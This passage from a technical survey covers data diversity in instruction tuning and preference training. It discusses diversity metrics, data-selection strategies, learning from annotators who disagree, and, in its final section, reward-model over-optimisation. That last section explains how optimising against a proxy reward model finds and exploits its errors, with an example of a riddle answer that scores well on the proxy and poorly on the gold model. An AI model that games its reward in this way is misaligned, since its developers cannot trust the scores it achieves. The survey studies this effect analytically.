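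A later version of the work, *PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), tested the measure on 400 instructions from Dolly, replacing up to 75% of them with close neighbours of the rest. PLDiv scores followed the share of non-redundant instructions more closely than the Vendi Score and several lexical measures did. The researchers also tested a version that measures loops instead of groups, using 90 problems that each had two different correct solutions. Both solutions start from the same question and end at the same answer, so together they form a loop. When the researchers replaced all the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other, the loop score fell by 59.5% and the Vendi Score by only 4.2%. The loop score could therefore help developers detect when a dataset of worked solutions has lost its alternative methods. But neither PLDiv paper compares the score with the performance of language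 models fine-tuned on the data.

Two other measures from 2026 do have such a test. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between performance and feature coverage, which FAC Synthesis is designed to increase.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, compare a dataset with a reference dataset. They calculate the cheapest way to move the dataset's points so that they match the reference, and subtract the cost of moving each point only to its nearest reference point. The difference is the extra cost of reaching parts of the reference that the dataset neglects:

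diversity = exp( −extra cost / average distance between two reference points )

Suppose half of the reference lies at 0 and half at 10, and the whole dataset lies at 0. Half of the dataset has to move 10 units, so the average extra distance is 5. The average distance between two randomly drawn reference points is also 5, which gives a diversity of exp(−1), or 0.37. A dataset split evenly between 0 and 10 would score 1.

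The team tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They made seven training sets of about the same size by having GPT-4.1 rewrite between 0.1% and 10% of the original problems many times. They then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each set and found a correlation of 0.973 between the diversity score and accuracy. All seven sets came from the same process and differed mainly in the number of original problems, so counting those problems would probably have ranked the sets in about the same order.

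## Varying the answers: a comparison of six strategies

Most of the experiments so far varied the prompts, or the prompts and answers together. *From Macro to Micro* varies them separately, comparing six strategies for choosing training data from one pool. Each strategy controls the variety of topics, tags or tokens in either the prompts or the answers. Varying the tokens in the answers helped most, and varying the tokens in the prompts did harm.

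### One pool, six strategies

The pool held 117,000 prompts from Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and LIMA. To keep the answers similar in quality, the team replaced the originals with new ones written by a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron. The team then built datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples, usually seven for each strategy and size, ranging from the least varied the strategy could produce (0%) to the most varied (100%).

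The team controlled topics by grouping the texts' embeddings into about 2,000 clusters and drawing examples from more or fewer of them. Clustering assigns each text a single topic, but a user may ask for several things in one prompt, such as a program, a particular output format and a way of handling errors. Tags can record each of these separately.

The tagging method comes from Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*. They asked ChatGPT to tag prompts without giving it a list to choose from, and got over 100,000 different tags. They dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, then merged spelling variants and tags with similar meanings, such as "information request" and "request for more information". They also combined tags that nearly always occurred together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem", which left about 6,600 tags.

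Lu and colleagues define a dataset's diversity as the share of all tags that it covers, and its complexity as the average number of tags per prompt. To test diversity alone, they trained 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on sets of 6,000 examples with about five tags per prompt. MT-Bench scores rose with coverage overall, but hardly changed between 50% and 90%. A random sample of 6,000 examples already covered 71.9% of the tags, which may help explain why random selection is hard to beat. When coverage was complete, models trained on sets with more tags per prompt also tended to score higher, so selecting by tags can help by adding complexity as well as diversity.

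For the token strategy, the *From Macro to Micro* team sorted tokens into three bands by how often they occurred in the data:

| Band | Occurrences | Typical contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | More than 500 | Articles, prepositions, numbers, word endings | "the", "into", "ing" |
| Middle | 10 to 500 | Most of the words that carry meaning | "wrap", "identical", "eleg" |
| Low | Fewer than 10 | Names, loanwords, typing errors | "Torre", "ajes" |

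Only the middle band counts towards diversity. An average example contains more than 20 such tokens, so the team couldn't control their number just by drawing from fewer groups. Instead, a program removes the examples with the most tokens found nowhere else, until the target number of distinct tokens is left. It then builds the dataset from the remaining examples, covering every token at least once before filling the other places with the highest-scoring examples:

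score of an example = sum over its middle-band tokens of 1 / (times the token is already in the dataset + α)

Here α is a small positive constant. A token that is still rare in the dataset adds more to the score than a common one.

### Scores against diversity

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each dataset. A judge compared the model's answers to the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts with those of a model trained on a random 10,000 examples, and a score of 50 means the two were equal. The team then fitted a straight line to the scores of each series. These are the slopes, in hundredths of a point per percentage point of diversity:

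| Examples | Prompts: topics | Prompts: tags | Prompts: tokens | Answers: topics | Answers: tags | Answers: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.37 | 4.93 | −5.45 | 0.73 | 3.61 | 5.35 |
| 20,000 | 1.67 | 3.75 | −2.83 | 0.97 | 1.71 | 6.68 |
| 30,000 | 1.45 | 2.07 | −1.80 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 10.06 |

A slope of 5.35 × 10⁻² means the fitted score rises by 5.35 points between the least and the most varied dataset. The percentages refer to each strategy's own range, so the slopes show how much a developer could gain from this pool, but not which strategy gains more from the same amount of variety. Each slope is also fitted to only about seven models.

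All the slopes for prompts move towards zero as the datasets grow, probably because a large dataset can't be very uniform. The pool has about 58 prompts per topic, so 10,000 examples need about 170 topics of average size and 30,000 need roughly 500. The same limit should apply to tokens in answers, so it is more surprising that their slope rises.

Nemotron wrote the training answers and also judged the tests, which could have inflated some scores. But the trend for answer tokens also appeared with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B as judges, and with the original answers instead of Nemotron's. With Llama-3-8B, scores also rose on MMLU and LiveBench, which don't need a model as judge.

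### Does the loss explain the difference?

The team's explanation is that SFT computes the loss only on answer tokens, so varied answers change what the model learns to write and make it harder for the model to overfit to a few common phrases. They also suggest that a model needs to see recurring patterns in prompts, which would explain why varying the prompts did harm.

The rest of the table doesn't fit this explanation well. If the effect depends on where the loss is computed, varied topics and tags should also help more in answers than in prompts, but they helped less at all three sizes. The negative slopes for prompt tokens may also have another cause, since the scoring formula favours long prompts. Across the datasets of 10,000, longer prompts went with slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.21).

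Other experiments show that the loss can be changed to include prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) compares 525 models, trained from five base models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights for the loss on prompt tokens and on answer tokens. The usual weights, 0 for prompts and 1 for answers, did not give the best average result for any of the 15 pairs of base model and dataset. That alone is weak evidence against them, because if all 35 combinations were equally good, any one of them would miss first place in all 15 cases about 65% of the time.

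Two other results bear more directly on the explanation. Training with the loss on prompts alone improved on the base models in four of five benchmarks when the data came from the large Tülu 2 collection, so prompt tokens can teach a model something when they count in the loss. The usual loss, which counts only answer tokens, made the training prompts less probable, while the probability of the answers barely changed in most models. Training on answers therefore changes how a model represents prompts, even when the loss leaves the prompts out.

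Training on the datasets with varied prompt tokens, and including those tokens in the loss, would test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the negative slope should shrink or reverse. The closest evidence from Chatterjee and colleagues suggests the opposite, because datasets with more varied prompt wording did best when prompts had a lower weight in the loss. But they compared only three datasets, which is too few to settle the question.

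### Longer answers

The gain from varied answer tokens might come from longer answers. Every extra middle-band token raises an example's score in the selection formula, so the program tends to choose long answers, and to remove them when it builds the least varied datasets. Across the datasets of 10,000 examples, answer length correlated more strongly with the models' scores (0.73) than the entropy of the answer tokens did (0.58), even though the strategy increases something close to that entropy.

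Training on longer answers may also improve a model, not just make its answers more appealing to judges who favor length. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. GPT-4 preferred this model to one trained on LIMA in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA model in 28.3%, although the two wrote answers of similar length. People told to ignore length preferred the long-answer model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. The second result is less conclusive because the full Alpaca model wrote shorter answers, and people may not be able to ignore the difference in length.

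*From Macro to Micro* therefore repeated its experiment with answers averaging about 500 tokens in every dataset. Scores rose with token variety much as before, so differences in average length can't be the whole reason for the trend at 10,000 examples. But the experiment doesn't show that length has no effect, which would require varying length while keeping token variety fixed. It also doesn't cover the datasets of 30,000 examples, where the slope was steepest.

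Of two answers of equal length, the one with more distinct middle-band tokens probably repeats itself less and contains more information. A dataset with more of these tokens probably also covers more subjects. Either difference could produce the trend without token variety being the cause.

### Words instead of tokens

When the team counted words instead of tokens and changed nothing else in the method, the clear upward trend disappeared. The team's explanation is that the model learns from tokens, and words divide the text differently. But the model receives every word as one or more tokens, all of which count in the loss. If variety among those tokens were enough to improve a model, some benefit from varied words should remain.

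The tokeniser used to choose the data doesn't seem to have to match the model's exactly either. Data chosen with Llama 2's tokeniser, which has a vocabulary of 32,000, still improved Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,000, though less steadily.

The frequency limits may be part of the reason. "Elegant", "elegance" and "elegantly" are three words, but they can share the token "eleg". Counting words instead of tokens splits such families into rarer items, so the same limits of 10 and 500 select a different part of the vocabulary. The benefit may therefore depend on which items the method is designed to vary, which the loss on answer tokens alone can't explain.

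### Varied content in a uniform style

Variety in answers can also do harm. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of answer to the same prompts: ones written by people, GPT-3.5 rewrites that kept the people's content, and answers GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch. The rewrites were more uniform in style than the human answers. The answers written from scratch were also more uniform in how predictable their content was, given the prompt.

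On 407 LIMA prompts, GPT-4 rated the three sets about equally helpful and correct. Llama-3-8B models trained on them won 1.9%, 3.6% and 5.7% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4. Coding results improved in the same order. But uniformity didn't make up for incorrect answers. Coding answers that Llama-2-13B wrote from scratch were just as uniform but much less correct, and training on them worked no better than training on human answers.

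Li and colleagues attribute the result to consistency, but the answers GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch were also more predictable on average, which may have made them easier for a base model to learn. Under either explanation, the result is compatible with the slopes for answer tokens, because one model wrote all the answers in the datasets behind those slopes. Their style was already fairly uniform, so selection mainly changed the vocabulary and content. Developers may do best with answers that vary in content but keep a similar style.

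### Choosing prompts by the spread of sampled answers

Answers can also guide the choice of prompts. Answer Divergence-Guided Selection (ADG), the method in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, has the model that is about to be trained answer each prompt five times at a high temperature. It turns each answer into an embedding of length 1 by averaging the model's internal states, and calculates two numbers:

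spread D = 1 − (length of the average embedding)²

shape I = 1 − (share of the variation that lies along its main direction)

score = (1 − λ) × D + λ × I

A λ of 0.4 worked best. Here are three simple cases, in which different kinds of answer have embeddings at right angles to each other:

| The five answers | Spread D | Shape I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three of one kind, two of another | 0.48 | 0 | 0.29 |
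| Five different kinds | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

If the model gives only two different answers to a prompt, the prompt scores zero for shape, because all the variation lies along one line. The method then groups the prompts into 1,000 clusters by meaning and takes the highest-scoring ones from each, in proportion to the cluster's size. It uses the five samples only for scoring and trains on the dataset's own single answer to each chosen prompt.

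The team chose 10,000 examples from each of three pools and compared ADG with seven other selection methods. The table shows average scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding, over five training runs:

| Model and pool | Full pool | Random | Best other method | ADG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, WizardLM | 49.6 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
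| Llama-3-8B, CoT | 40.2 | 38.7 | 44.3 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WizardLM | 63.3 | 64.7 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoT | 59.4 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 62.7 |

ADG beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.5 points. Long answers don't explain its lead over the other methods. On Alpaca-GPT4, its chosen answers averaged 193 tokens, compared with 282 for SuperFiltering, the best other method there. The mix of tasks may explain part of the lead, because ADG chose more mathematics and fewer writing prompts, and none of the tests involved open-ended writing. Both models had also been instruction-tuned before, so a subset may score better partly because it does less damage to existing skills.

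ADG is sensitive to its settings. With Llama-3-8B and Alpaca-GPT4, using only the spread or only the shape gave a score of about 44, below random selection, as did using 200 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000. Sampling ten answers per prompt instead of five lowered the score from 50.9 to 45.7. The team suggests that extra samples bring in odd answers that distort the measurement. But at the same temperature, more samples shouldn't raise the proportion of odd answers, and they should make the estimate of the spread more accurate. The drop therefore casts some doubt on whether spread is what makes a prompt useful, even though ADG did well on all three pools.

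The scores also seem to depend more on the prompt than on the particular model's weaknesses. When Qwen2.5-7B chose the examples for Llama-3-8B, the result was 50.2, almost as good as when Llama-3-8B chose its own.

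## Preference data from people who disagree: Soft Preference Learning

Varied answers in SFT data can make a model's output more varied, but a diverse group of annotators doesn't have the same effect in preference training. When people disagree about which of two answers is better, the usual methods train the model to give the more popular one almost every time.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

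Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result for a fixed prompt with two fixed answers. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula matches this split exactly when

r(A) − r(B) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives

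odds of A = starting odds × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ) = starting odds × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the starting odds are 1. With p = 0.6, the annotators' odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A β of 0.1 raises this to the tenth power, which is about 57.7, so the model gives answer A 57.7/58.7, or about 98%, of the time. Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

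| Annotators who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Nearly 100% |

The choice of annotators therefore matters mainly when it changes which answer the majority prefers. With β = 0.1, recruiting annotators who bring p down from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the model's share of answer A by less than two percentage points. Bringing p down from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers that share from 98% to 2%.

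The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the split correctly, and errors in the reward model can make the effect stronger. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models trained on several conflicting preference sources tend to give extreme scores, and that smaller models are more affected by the conflict. A 60% majority should produce a score difference of 0.41. If the reward model gives a difference of 1 instead, the odds at β = 0.1 rise from about 58 to about 22,000.

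### Splitting the penalty in two

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, starts from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(model‖reference) = cross-entropy(model, reference) − entropy(model)

The cross-entropy is high when the model writes text to which the reference gives a low probability. The entropy is high when the model spreads its own probability over many answers. SPL gives each a separate weight and maximises

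average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

For two answers, the result is

odds of A = (starting odds)^(β/α) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference training. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of annotators prefer A (p = 0.6). The trained model then gives A 88% of the time when α is 0.2, and 60% of the time, matching the annotators, when α is 1. Ordinary training with β = 1 would also give 60%, but a penalty that large also keeps the model close to the reference in every other respect.

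A large α also weakens the influence of the reference model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, an answer that was 1,000 times as likely as another under the reference keeps only a twofold advantage. Since the reference helps keep the text fluent, this may be one reason why quality fell when α was too high. SPL worked best at settings between ordinary training and full proportionality.

The ratio α/β acts like a temperature for whole answers. SPL flattens the distribution over complete answers without changing how they rank by probability. Ordinary temperature changes the probabilities at every token, so small risks of error add up over a long answer. If it creates a 1% chance of a nonsense token at each position, about 95% of 300-token answers will contain at least one.

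To test output variety, the team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. They compared SPL with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same best policy as ordinary preference training but learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each model wrote 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The team then paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings. Its lead was smaller over sampling methods that also discard improbable tokens, and it beat all of these in six of the nine.

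For problem solving, the team trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, a large set of model-made preferences, and sampled 128 solutions to each mathematics problem. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. These are some of the success rates:

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
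| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% |

Variety helps when a problem is hard and the model gets many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Raising s from 0.1% to 1% raises the chance of success in 128 attempts from 12% to 72%. On an easy problem, s can fall from 34% to 24% and the model will still almost certainly solve it at least once. But someone must recognise the correct attempt. With only one attempt, DPO did better. SPL's advantage on hard problems was also less clear when the experiments used each method with min-p, a sampler that discards improbable tokens. DPO then did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL on hard MATH problems.

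The calibration results are more consistent. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%. On the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO made the model less well calibrated than it was before preference training. SPL with a higher α/β made it better calibrated than the starting model, with accuracy similar to DPO's.

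### Preferring rare good answers to common bad ones

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the loss alone and change which pairs of answers the model learns from. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, the groups contain scores of at least 7 and at most 3.
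3. The program pairs the rarest answer in the top group, as the preferred one, with the most common answer in the bottom group.
4. The model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.

An answer can count as rare because the model gives it a low probability, because it uses unusual words, or because another language model rates it as rare. Standard DPO pairs would use the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, regardless of how common they were.

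In one test, the team asked the model 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The team measured variety as the number of different values divided by the number of correctly formatted outputs, averaged over the three attributes. After training on freshly generated answers, the model scored 8.5% with DPO and 54.1% with DivPO, and nearly all outputs were correctly formatted in both cases. DivPO therefore produced more than six times as many different values as DPO. This is a gain of 45.6 percentage points, not the 45.6% improvement the paper reports.

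In this task, models can vary their outputs without losing reward, because every correctly formatted output earns the same reward. In a second test, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. With a threshold of 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, while the average reward was 6.4% lower. The gain was smaller when the original Llama model turned the lists into full stories: the stories from DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's, with a slightly lower reward.

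DivPO doesn't solve the problem of disagreement, because it still uses one reward model's scores to separate good answers from bad ones. If the minority's favourite answer gets a low score, DivPO will never select it as the preferred one, however rare it is.

### Asking more people and offering them different answers

Recruiting a broader pool of annotators reveals little if all the answers they compare express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) begins with a survey of 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, people chose among a default Llama answer, two answers that expressed opposite values, and a balanced one. Some prompts contrasted traditional values with secular-rational ones, and others contrasted survival values, which stress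 economic and physical security, with self-expression.

People differed widely within each country but not much between countries. In English, all 21 language models tested leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. The 41% understates how popular the models' usual answers are, because it excludes every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. Those cases made up 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India.

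Developers usually sample the candidate answers independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled this way included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival answer. These shares rose to 60% and 53% when the team asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, without mentioning any of the four values in the prompt. The team calls this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

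They then tested what a model could learn from each type of candidate set. The prompts came from PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations with people from 75 countries. GPT-4o, acting as the annotator, picked the answer closest to a chosen value, and the team trained a separate model for each value. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after SFT and DPO, beat its original version at expressing the chosen value, where 50% means no change.

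| Value | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Asking one model for different answers worked better than sampling from 21 models, which were too similar to one another. The same judge chose the training answers and graded the results. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can learn a given preference, but the experiment doesn't show how people would rate the trained models or that one model can serve people with opposing values.

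Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first prompt in a conversation, annotators saw three deliberately different answers and one default answer. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can estimate p for a single prompt, which is impossible with only one judgement per prompt.

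The annotators are less representative than the survey sample. They all needed to know some English, many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. The team selected 2,215 annotators to form subsets roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance them by education. The tuned models in the table were not trained on this dataset, so the paper does not show how training on it would affect a model.

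### When disagreement is noise or one answer is right

Annotators don't always disagree because their values differ. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, and that much of this is thought to be random error. If so, amplifying the majority view removes errors, as a vote would. Suppose 60% of annotators recognise the correct answer to a factual question. A model trained to match that split would be wrong 40% of the time, while ordinary training with β = 0.1 would make it wrong only 2% of the time. But when the majority believes something false, ordinary training amplifies the false belief.

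*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether a judgement reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. People may answer without having an opinion, form one on the spot because of the wording, or understand a word such as "helpful" differently. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority harmfulness verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts are more accurate. Consistency checks also miss people who reliably interpret the question in an unintended way.

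Discarding disagreement can also remove useful information. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people and found that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did.

Even when disagreement is genuine, a model whose answers match the split in preferences may not satisfy more users. If 60% of users want answer A and 40% want B, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A model that randomly gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. The case for proportional output therefore rests on fairness, or on exposing people to more than one view. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that always giving the same answer to a controversial question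 may be unfair because any one answer leaves out relevant considerations. It also describes a less random option, in which a single response lists several answers that together represent what people want.

### A separate reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tries to protect minorities without making the output random. It trains several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

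The team used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. As the ratio of majority to minority annotators rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. On the same pair of groups, a model trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the original language model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. Training with a single reward model gave 56.0% and 52.0% at a ratio of 1:1, and 55.1% and 45.1% at 10:1. The 1:1 results are the fairer comparison, because the groups appear to have been equal in size when the team trained MaxMin-RLHF.

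These tests used only 50 prompts, and real annotators are unlikely to fall into two such clear groups. The method works best when one answer can please everyone. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a short, positive review suited both. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one. MaxMin-RLHF doesn't reward the model for giving more than one acceptable answer. Putting the worst-off group first can also give a very small group, or a cluster of careless annotators, a large influence.

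## Reward-model over-optimisation and the spread of preference data

Even when annotators agree, a reward model misjudges some answers, so training a language model against it can lead to over-optimisation. Measuring this effect requires knowing the true quality of thousands of answers at every stage of training, and having people rate them each time would be too expensive.

### A reward model in place of people

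Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, solved this problem by using a large reward model in place of the annotators. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

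They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters, but it changes which answers come out, and a formula gives the resulting distance from the original model:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold model always labels a given comparison the same way, so the basic design leaves out disagreement among annotators. It also leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what they want. The proxies may share some of the gold model's errors, since both are reward models built on GPT-3. Shared errors would make over-optimisation look milder than it would be with human annotators.

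### Where the gold score peaks

In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

gold score with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

The score starts at zero by definition. α sets how fast it rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

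peak at d = α / (2β), with a gold score of α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β × log d, so

peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β × exp(α/β − 1)

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n (these values are invented). The gold score then peaks at d = 2:

| d | KL | Answers per prompt (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
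| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

If better data lowered β to 0.2, the peak would move to d = 2.5 and rise to 1.25. A better proxy therefore raises the peak and lets the developer optimise for longer before reaching it. Under reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.5 would put the peak at d = 2.72, with a gold score of 1.36.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold near the start. Reinforcement learning peaked at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation.

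In these experiments, a KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early works only if the developer knows where the gold score peaks, and the proxy score doesn't show this.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, then

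expected gold score = proxy score × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn to score answers higher the longer they are, without limit. It will then give high scores to answers far longer than any in those comparisons, even when the extra length no longer helps.

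Optimisation makes such errors much more common than in ordinary output. Suppose that one answer in 200 is of an unfamiliar kind that the proxy wrongly scores above everything else. The chance that the proxy selects such an answer is about 2% with n = 4 and over 99% with n = 1,000. Unfamiliar answers that the proxy underrates don't offset this, because the proxy never selects them. A test on randomly sampled answers would hardly detect the problem, since the proxy scores 99.5% of them correctly.

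One prompt in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 1,000, it selected a sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold score doesn't decline steadily for a single prompt. With n = 30,000, the proxy selected an answer about potholes that had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

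### More comparisons

When Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on different amounts of data, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The team also checked whether the small datasets had given the proxies too few training steps. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss on held-out comparisons to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The gold scores showed the same pattern, so the proxies needed more distinct comparisons, not just more training steps. But more comparisons also bring new prompts and answers, so this test doesn't separate the effect of amount from that of variety.

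Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gold score should depend on the amount of data. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, then for a model within a KL divergence of K from the original,

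gain in gold score ≤ σ × √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and K large enough not to limit the gain, the maximum gain is 3.26 with 10,000 comparisons and 3.90 with 100,000. Ten times as much data thus raises the maximum by only 20%. The formula also suggests that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a larger K can't raise the maximum and risks over-optimisation.

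The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy). For that proxy, log M fitted almost as well (0.990), but a straight line in M fitted badly (0.571). The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

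This experiment doesn't isolate variety either, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts rose from 2 to 1,000 along with M. The theory can't isolate the effect of variety because it assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about any other answer. Under that assumption, 300,000 comparisons of completely different answers would allow a gain of only 0.56σ, the average advantage of the better of two answers. The experiment used such separate pairs, and its results still improved with more data because real reward models generalise from the answers they have seen.

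### The same amount of data, spread differently

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, come closer to separating the two. In each of four rounds, the latest language model generated new answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared them. They then trained a new proxy and optimised the original SFT model against it.

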